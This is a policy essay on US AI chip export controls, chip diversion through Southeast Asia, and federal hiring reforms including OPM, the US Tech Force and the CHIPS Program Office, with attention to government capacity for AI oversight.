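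That announcement caused confusion about an older rule. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips are going to a subsidiary in another country. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* explains that the diffusion rule had moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations, so exporters could wonder whether it had disappeared with the rest of the diffusion rule. BIS did not clarify until 31 May 2026, in new guidance, that the requirement had stayed in force throughout, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

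The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) also told legitimate data centre operators that, until further notice, they did not have to stop using the chips they already had, even if they might have received them without a valid licence. A requirement that exporters might reasonably have thought was no longer in force can't have deterred them much, and operators who had misread it kept their chips. But the guidance doesn't prove that BIS ignored every violation during the year of doubt.

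The administration has lifted or suspended other rules too. In May 2025 it began requiring a licence to export chip design software, and in July it dropped the requirement. In September it published a rule extending the restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they owned at least half of, then suspended it for a year from 10 November, according to the Federal Register (2025). ITIF complained that nobody could tell whether the administration's controls were meant to win trade concessions, raise revenue or slow China down.

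BIS has also been short of staff. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the agency processed licences more slowly and dealt less with the public, amid high staff turnover and a long government shutdown. CSET's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) describes a Bloomberg article that linked staff shortages to delays in the administration's own plan to sell more chips abroad. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* points out that more licensed trade also means more conditions to monitor. Ball's strategy would therefore give BIS more work than a ban would, because officials would have to count the chips and check the buyers as well as look for smugglers.

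The least predictable use of export controls was on AI models rather than chips. They were the legal basis for making Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models from 12 June until 1 July 2026. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) covers the case. A June interview with ChinaTalk discussed why Trump had taken one of the models, Fable, offline. Export controls let the government act at once, without a new law on AI safety, but companies then have to guess when it will do so again. In October Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, suggested that export controls could keep AI laboratories in line, as Stan reported in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (2026).

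### Chips that pass through Malaysia

Ruiz's strongest objection to a quota was that buyers in Malaysia could pass chips on to partners in China. Fist had estimated that about 100,000 controlled chips reached China through the black market in 2024. Ball replied that whatever the rule was, the United States had to know who was breaking it and where. He said intelligence agencies could share far more with BIS than they did, and that the amount of easy progress to be made "boggles the mind."

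Ball was less sure about location verification, a technical check on which country a chip is in. The AI Action Plan recommends exploring the idea, but he said he wasn't technical enough to know whether it was feasible or would create a security weakness. In one version, a server at a known place sends a message to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, BIS under Biden had already made one kind of authorisation for foreign data centres depend on being able to verify that chips had not left the country, and named this timing method as a possible way to do it.

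The Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised places, was moving through Congress in April 2026 (Wired-Gov, *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, 2026). In mid-November the Senate was still considering proposals for the Commerce Department to track chips (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026).

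By then there was a real case similar to Ruiz's hypothetical. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that passed through the country to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere. Megaspeed also rented computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Location verification might catch diversion but not rental, because rented chips stay where they are supposed to be.

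The Megaspeed case also suggests that Ball put too much weight on information. Tang reports that the Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024, and that its agents visited Megaspeed's sites with Singapore police in June 2025. Yet the department did not add the company to the Entity List until 23 November 2026. By then Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive; he returned after eleven days. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that the department had acted late, and Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Officials had known enough to be suspicious for two years, and better intelligence would not have settled whether to risk a quarrel with Beijing.

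On 16 November BIS issued a 132-page rule to close the rental loophole, Johnson reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Foreign data centres that serve companies from countries such as China and Russia must now identify who is using their chips. The rule also tightens licensing for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It took effect immediately, without the usual public comment period, though companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the new licences. Singling out five countries as risky resembles the kind of grouping that Ball thought had caused offence. The rule will also be hard to enforce, since a Chinese company could rent chips through an intermediary that the data centre fails to trace.

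Ball had told Ruiz that this White House, unlike Biden's, generally left such rules to the Commerce Department. But the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the November rule, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December 2026. In January Singh had proposed a Department of Economic Security, because responsibility for sanctions, tariffs and export controls is split among several agencies. A single department might have prevented the public argument between the Treasury and Commerce. But Trump, who said he understood both sides, would still have had to choose between confronting China and keeping the peace.

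### Whether controls slow China down

Some critics think better enforcement would make a bad policy worse. Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, argues that controls push Chinese firms towards local suppliers and so create the rival Washington fears. He points out that Beijing started a $47 billion chip fund in 2024 and discourages companies from buying Nvidia's products. Singh cites much the same behaviour to argue the opposite, that selling Beijing more American chips won't stop it from replacing them if it is determined to do so anyway. They disagree partly about whether the controls caused Beijing's push for domestic chips, and the dates don't settle it, because Document 79 and the first broad chip controls both date from 2022.

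China has found ways around the limits. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a more advanced processor than the controls were supposed to allow. The processor's manufacturer lacked the best lithography machines, so it built up the fine patterns through several simpler exposures, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. The AI company DeepSeek got more out of the weaker H800 chips it could buy legally by reprogramming 20 of the 132 processing units on each one to manage traffic between chips, according to the think tank ICLE. But *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) reports that controls on equipment have also caused shortages, severe bottlenecks and low yields of usable chips in Chinese factories. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner 2026) concludes that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership, which also needs investment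 at home.

A delay matters more if the next few years are decisive, for instance because AI systems start to build their own successors. Rhodium Group estimated how much more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms under two policies. In one, Trump makes deals and lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers. In the other, the government stops smuggling and unregulated rentals and withdraws the H200 licences.

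| | Lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking does badly | Lead in 2030 if it does well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

These figures allow a rough test of Mueller's objection. If he is right that strict controls would turn a weak Chinese chip industry into a strong one, the American lead in computing power would be about fivefold in 2030 under either policy, but much larger in 2027 under strict enforcement. The estimates leave out the sales American companies would lose, and computing power is only one ingredient of good AI. Strict enforcement also requires an agency that can find the chips and a president willing to act on what it finds. Rhodium Group expects an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's technology advisers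 keep gaining and losing influence.

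## Hiring staff and building organisations that can do the work

Chip controls and the AI Action Plan both need capable staff in the agencies. Whether the agencies can find them depends partly on the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring and firing rules for the federal civil service. Its director, Scott Kupor, previously spent 16 years at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Ruiz interviewed him for Statecraft in December 2025 (*99.8% of Federal Employees Get Good Performance Reviews. Why?*) and again in June 2026, with his adviser Noah Peters (*Merit vs. Tenure*). Both interviews are about the workforce in general, but in the first Kupor mentioned AI as an example of a field where the government lacks people with recent training.

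### How the government hires

Judge Glock, an economic historian at the Manhattan Institute, described the usual government hiring procedure in Statecraft's August 2025 interview *Four Ways to Fix Government HR*. A manager writes a job description and posts it on a central website. Applications go first to a personnel specialist, who may search them for keywords and then sorts the applicants into groups. Applicants also rate their own skills, and those who call themselves experts do best. The manager sees only the top group. Glock said some agencies have moved away from this procedure but it is still very common. David Shulkin, a former Secretary of Veterans Affairs, urged people to apply to his department but never saw their applications. Instead, the screening sent him candidates with no healthcare experience.

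Kupor blames the self-ratings on fear of lawsuits. The government used to give applicants a written exam, but minority applicants scored lower on average. A court settlement in the early 1980s, the Luevano decree, ended the exam's use, and agencies then avoided other tests in case those also led to lawsuits. The decree ended in the summer of 2025, and a bipartisan 2024 law requires agencies to hire on merit. OPM now hopes to buy existing tests for jobs such as nursing and software development, and to write its own for jobs that exist only in government. Kupor also wants interviews, partly because an applicant could use AI to take the coding test.

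Military veterans get 5 to 10 extra points on a 100-point scale, and disabled veterans go to the top of the list in traditional competitive hiring. Veterans make up 28 per cent of the civilian federal workforce and about 5 per cent of workers generally. Peters said some of this gap reflects their suitability for defence and law enforcement jobs.

Pay follows a scale of 15 grades with ten steps in each, and employees mostly climb the steps by staying in the job. Congress controls the maximum, which Statecraft put at about $195,000. But OPM can approve higher pay for up to 800 people with critical skills, and the president could raise that number. Kupor didn't know about this power before he took the job, and he suspects many managers still don't. Some officials overlook Other Transaction Authority, Ruiz's favourite example, because they don't know about it either.

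### Why nearly everyone gets a good review

Most agencies rate employees from 1 to 5, and a 3 means "fully successful". Kupor told Ruiz that about 70 per cent get a 4 or 5, and only 0.2 per cent get less than a 3. (He also said 98 per cent get a 3 or better, which is inconsistent with the 0.2 per cent figure, and in a television interview publicised by OPM he gave that figure as 0.3 per cent.) Ruiz said fewer than 6,000 people lost their jobs for poor performance or misconduct in 2024, which is also about 0.2 per cent of the workforce. Kupor thought 5 to 10 per cent would be normal in a company.

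His explanation on television was that removing a poor performer is so hard that "nobody bothers". Glock gave Ruiz the details. The manager has to document the poor performance and give the employee time to improve. An employee who still loses the job can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent agency, and then to the courts. Union members can go to arbitration first, where Glock says they win about half the time. He estimates that the whole process takes six to twelve months. A manager who gives a bad rating is therefore likely to face a long dispute, and the employee may keep the job anyway. This is a good reason to distrust the ratings, but it also means we can't use them to work out how many federal employees are bad at their jobs.

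OPM first tried limiting high ratings. It allowed no more than 30 per cent of senior executives to get a 4 or 5 and advised agencies to give those executives 60 per cent of the bonus money. In September 2026 it set a 40 per cent limit on high ratings for federal employees, according to Federal News Network's *OPM sets 40% cap on high performance ratings for federal employees* (2026). These limits should make bonuses more meaningful. But an employee who drops from a 4 to a 3 still has a good review, so the share of employees with good reviews could stay at 99.8 per cent.

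OPM has also taken more control of disputes. Wagner (2026), in *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals*, describes regulations that move several kinds of appeal from the Board to OPM. The Revolving Door Project, a group critical of the administration, had warned that presidential appointees could then reject appeals en masse. Wagner (2026), in *Unions*, reports that a coalition of unions sued in August over OPM's new powers and the criteria for employee ratings. The unions argue that the changes evade the 1978 law on which the modern civil service is based.

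### Layoffs, departures and rehiring

When an agency abolishes jobs, it has to rank its staff for retention under rules that have changed little in 40 years. Employees with more than three years' service rank highest. Within each group, disabled veterans rank above other veterans, who rank above everyone else. Length of service then decides the order, with an adjustment for performance. An excellent engineer who arrived last year will usually lose their job before a mediocre one who has been there for ten years. People who lose their posts can also displace colleagues in lower posts, so a single cut may affect many jobs.

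Kupor and Peters want layoffs to depend first on performance. Under their proposal, three years of top ratings would earn 21 points, veterans would get another 3 to 5, and length of service would only break ties. The proposal was still going through the regulatory process when Ruiz interviewed them in June. Peters said that the Defense Department has ranked people this way since 2017. But because 70 per cent of employees have a 4 or 5, many will have nearly the same score, and veteran status or seniority will often still decide who is laid off. Peters acknowledged that the ratings don't distinguish enough between people. The new rule would therefore work well only if managers began to rate their staff more honestly.

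Formal layoffs were so cumbersome that in 2025 the administration mostly paid people to leave. By Kupor's count, a little over 300,000 left that year, which reduced the workforce from about 2.4 million to 2.1 million. Only about 25,000 of them were laid off or were dismissed while on probation, when employees have less protection. Many of the others took "deferred resignation", which gave them about eight months' pay to leave. Some took early retirement or other buyouts, and some would have left anyway. When Ruiz said that the administration had still pushed people to leave, Kupor agreed that it had wanted a smaller workforce. He admitted in June that deferred resignation was expensive and that agencies could not always control who took it. OPM has since added the paid leave used for deferred resignation to its regulations, according to Federal News Network's *OPM cements rule allowing paid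 leave for ‘workforce realignment’ reasons* (2026).

Ruiz also pressed Kupor about people agencies had dismissed or paid to leave and then wanted back. The tax service rehired thousands, the National Weather Service brought back about 100 meteorologists, and the health department told about 500 people that their layoffs no longer applied. Kupor replied that companies make the same mistakes. He said executives often cut too little at first, so they push managers to cut more and then discover that some of the jobs were essential, which he said was "not a failure of the process."

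That answer is too generous, because a company that cuts too deeply has at least tried to choose the jobs it can do without. Many of the federal employees who were dismissed were on probation, and they were picked because the rules made them easy to dismiss. Ruiz has noted that they included good people who had recently been promoted. Agencies lost many of their new AI specialists in the same way. Ruiz asked Kupor whether the early layoffs should have followed the kind of workforce planning that OPM now wants from every agency each year, but Kupor said he hadn't been there and couldn't judge. Glock, who wants firing to be much easier, told Ruiz that some of the broad layoffs had been counterproductive and that the seniority rules had made them worse.

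Ruiz has a mixed opinion of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which drove the early cuts. He told Kupor he was open to the idea that the federal government employs too many people, and he criticises layoffs by seniority. But he has opposed DOGE's cuts at USAID, the foreign aid agency that helped deliver the AIDS programme PEPFAR. These positions are compatible, because a smaller workforce can be more or less capable depending on which work stops.

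### States that dropped job protection

Glock mainly argues that participants in the federal debate ignore what states have already done. Since the 1990s more than 20 states have loosened their employment rules, some by moving to at-will employment, in which an employer can dismiss someone for almost any reason. (The Partnership for Public Service's *At-Will Employment* notes that laws against discrimination and whistleblower retaliation still apply.) A Democratic governor made the change in Georgia, and Texas lets each agency decide how to hire. Managers in some states can also pay much more for rare skills. In his only reference to AI, Glock said that a computer operator might be someone who knows how to use a spreadsheet or someone who programs the most advanced AI systems. A manager in South Carolina or Florida could pay the programmer 50 per cent above the market rate.

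Glock says such reforms haven't revived the nineteenth-century practice of politicians giving government jobs to their supporters, which is what opponents fear. A 2013 study of personnel managers in six states found little sign of this, and only about 5 to 10 per cent of people in such surveys could recall politics affecting a decision. A 2002 study of Texas, Florida and Georgia found that people in the civil service overwhelmingly approved of the reforms, and a dissertation found that managers and employees in at-will states reported better retention and productivity.

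Nearly all of this is opinion. Managers who have gained power over their staff have a reason to like the change, and people who lost their jobs for political reasons are no longer there to answer a survey. Ruiz noted that Don Moynihan, a scholar of public administration, is less convinced that such reforms would help the federal government. He suggested that Moynihan and Glock would both want better evidence on hiring and firing than surveys, and Glock agreed. Glock called the evidence against public-sector collective bargaining much stronger, but that evidence concerns a separate reform.

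Personnel records provide a better test. *Service First* examines 171,354 Florida state employees from 2000 to early 2004, some of whom lost their protection in July 2001. It finds no evidence that those employees were more likely to leave in the next few quarters than colleagues who kept theirs. But officials who stay do damage if they stop telling their bosses unwelcome things, and neither departures nor surveys of managers would reveal that.

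Ruiz also objected that talented people might stay away if federal jobs became less secure while the pay limit stayed, because federal employees have traditionally accepted lower pay in return for security. Glock thought the people who care most about security tend to be weaker performers, but he accepted that this would be a problem unless pay could rise. The states he admires changed pay as well as job protections. OPM can make dismissal easier by regulation, but only Congress can raise the top of the main pay scale.

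### The US Tech Force

Only 7 per cent of federal employees are under 30, compared with 22 or 23 per cent of other workers. Kupor told Ruiz that unless this changes, "we certainly won't solve the tech and AI needs the government has." He thinks the government has been making the wrong offer, because people in their twenties don't choose a job for the next 40 years. He would rather promise them interesting problems for two or three years, after which they could join a technology company.

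A few days after that first interview, OPM launched the US Tech Force, which recruits mostly early-career technologists for two-year terms in federal agencies. It aimed to hire 1,000 in its first group. Only ten had started work by May 2026, and about 60 by June. In mid-November, FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reported that about 500 were at work. An Energy Department official complained that bringing in recruits takes too long even after the programme has found them. Another official, Pete Waterman, wrote in a post that veterans' preference had made hiring difficult, and his agency then temporarily put him on leave. Kupor himself had called federal hiring a "heavyweight process" in Nextgov's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026).

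Half the target is still a good result by past standards. According to *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the Institute for Law and AI, the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired about 250 people in its first year, and the last group in the US Digital Corps, another programme, had 70. But some of the new engineers are filling gaps that the Trump administration created. It closed 18F, an in-house technology team, in March 2025, nine months before it launched the Tech Force. Newhouse (2026) observes in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook* that the Biden administration used the same recruiting methods as Kupor.

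Ruiz pointed out in June that even a fully staffed Tech Force would be tiny next to the federal workforce. Kupor's larger goal is for a third of new hires to be early in their careers, and OPM made it government-wide guidance in August. He called this very ambitious "from a 7% base". The comparison is misleading because 7 per cent is the share of all employees who are under 30. The share of young people among new hires could already be much higher. Young recruits will also have little protection in the next round of layoffs unless the seniority rules change.

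### The CHIPS Program Office

Congress gave the new CHIPS Program Office in the Commerce Department unusual freedom from these rules. Congress had passed the CHIPS Act in 2022 because the American share of semiconductor manufacturing had fallen from about 40 per cent to 10 per cent, and no American factory made the most advanced chips. The office had $39 billion to persuade companies to build factories in the United States. Ruiz interviewed three of its founders in December 2025 for Statecraft's *Did the CHIPS "Everything Bagel"...Work?* Mike Schmidt ran the office, Todd Fisher came from the private equity firm KKR to lead its investments, and Sara Meyers was in charge of operations. They were also writing about what they had learned for Factory Settings, an IFP project.

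Schmidt was the first employee. He had $780 million for running costs, which was 2 per cent of the programme's money and had to last 20 to 30 years. When he told Meyers the figure at her job interview, she assumed he had got it wrong. About 30 people on loan from elsewhere in the department helped to start the work. The office had 100 staff by June 2023 and eventually hired about 180. The law let the office pay up to 25 of them more than senior civil servants earn. The Office of Personnel Management also let it use quicker hiring procedures that gave it more choice over whom to hire. Meyers had never been able to fill a post that way in her 16 years in government.

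These powers helped because the leaders spent a lot of time using them. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo recruited people personally, and one of her most senior aides recruited full-time. Fisher found bankers and chip engineers near retirement, and younger people willing to interrupt lucrative careers. Five or ten staff came after hearing Schmidt and Fisher on a finance podcast. At the end of 2023, the office took an average of 67 days to hire someone, while Meyers put the usual federal time at about 101 days.

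The department's inspector general nevertheless criticised the office for hiring without a comprehensive workforce plan, which OPM recommends. Meyers thought this absurd, because the office had beaten its hiring goals. She and her colleagues had chosen experienced leaders for each team and told them to find the best people. The case is awkward for Kupor's view that annual workforce plans will make agencies better at staffing. A plan might have helped DOGE, which was cutting organisations it didn't understand, but it would have added little in an office whose leaders knew what work they were hiring for.

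### How the office gave out the money

The CHIPS office spent its first six months writing the rules for applicants, and about half of that time went to dealing with comments from other agencies. NASA, for example, wanted the document to make clear that chip factories in space would be eligible, and Schmidt's team replied that the law required them to be in America. Most grant programmes score each application and add up the points. The CHIPS office instead set a minimum standard in six categories, gave the most weight to economic and national security, and used its judgement beyond that. Schmidt worried that under a formal scoring system, a company as important as TSMC could fail on a technicality and the office would have to change its rules to let it in.

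Staff then estimated how large a grant would make each project profitable enough for the company to go ahead. This was partly guesswork, and companies had a strong incentive to ask for too much. The makers of the most advanced chips requested about $75 billion in total and got about $25 billion. The office also used small payments as leverage, offering to fund part of a factory already under construction if the company promised to build two more.

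Critics on both the left and right had accused the programme of "everything-bagel liberalism", or loading industrial policy with unrelated social goals. They usually cited its request for childcare plans, and Ruiz told his guests that he sympathised with the broader criticism. Schmidt said he had spent hundreds of hours negotiating with companies, perhaps 30 minutes of them on childcare. Most of the negotiation was about the size and timing of payments, and then about contracts setting out who would bear the risk if something went wrong. A TSMC lawyer told him that Japan had no such contract and simply paid the company when it showed evidence of its investment.

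Laws that other institutions administer caused worse trouble. The Davis-Bacon Act of 1931 sets minimum wages for construction workers on federally funded projects, and the Labor Department enforces it. When a company took money for a factory it had already started, someone had to check what every contractor had paid since work began, which could mean tracing 20,000 people who had left the site. Fisher had never heard of the law and said they should have prepared for it much earlier. They had prepared for environmental reviews, but Congress then exempted most of their projects from those reviews.

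By January 2025 the office had awarded $34 billion. Its founders also point to more than $600 billion in announced private investment, and Fisher expects the United States to make 20 per cent of the world's most advanced logic chips by 2030. The awards are a solid achievement for an office that began with one employee. It is harder to credit the office with the private investment, because some of the announced factories may never be built and companies might have built others anyway.

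Raimondo reviewed the biggest deals every Monday and asked what she could do to help. Howard Lutnick later used his time as secretary very differently, reviewing contracts. But no Cabinet secretary can give every programme as much attention as Raimondo gave this one, and Fisher told Schmidt near the end that nothing about their work seemed "repeatable or sustainable". Factory Settings is their attempt to make that work repeatable and sustainable. In the interview, they mentioned AI only as a reason advanced chips matter and drew no lessons for AI policy.

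### Work without early results

The CHIPS office could count signed contracts within two years, but some public projects take much longer to show comparable results. Jason Matheny spoke to Ruiz about forecasting research at IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. Nobody can score a forecast until the outcome is known, and one correct prediction may be luck. IARPA therefore ran tournaments in which teams answered the same large set of questions over several years, to compare their methods.

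UK Biobank took even longer to produce results. Rory Collins, who led it, told Ruiz that it had none to show at its ten-year review. The project collects samples and health information from about half a million volunteers, most of them healthy when they joined, and researchers can't learn much about the causes of a disease until enough volunteers develop it. A reviewer who looked only for findings would have closed a project that scientists around the world now use. Patient funders can also end up supporting bad projects, so in the meantime they need to check other signs of progress, such as whether volunteers are joining and the samples are usable.

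### Hiring for an AI emergency

The hiring rules matter most for AI when the government needs experts quickly. The Institute for Law and AI examined this problem in a 2025 report on bringing in experts during a crisis. The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models lasted 19 days, but federal hiring usually takes about 101. At that pace, an agency that started hiring a specialist on the first day would have filled the job about 82 days after the restrictions ended. Even the CHIPS office, which had special powers and a Cabinet secretary making calls, took 67 days on average to hire someone.

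An agency in that position would have to borrow people from elsewhere in government, as the CHIPS office did at first, which works only if somebody has already hired them. OPM's power to pay more for critical skills could help attract AI researchers, but agencies would have to use it before the need arises. Many of the people who best understand the newest models also work for the companies the government would be investigating. Ruiz joked to Kupor that the Revolving Door Project would "have a fit" at his wish for people to move freely between government and business. Kupor replied that a few people would break the conflict-of-interest rules, but this was no reason to make everyone else stay for 40 years. That is reasonable for most software engineers, but less reassuring when someone is deciding whether a former employer's model is safe to release, especially if the agency hired that person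 in a hurry.
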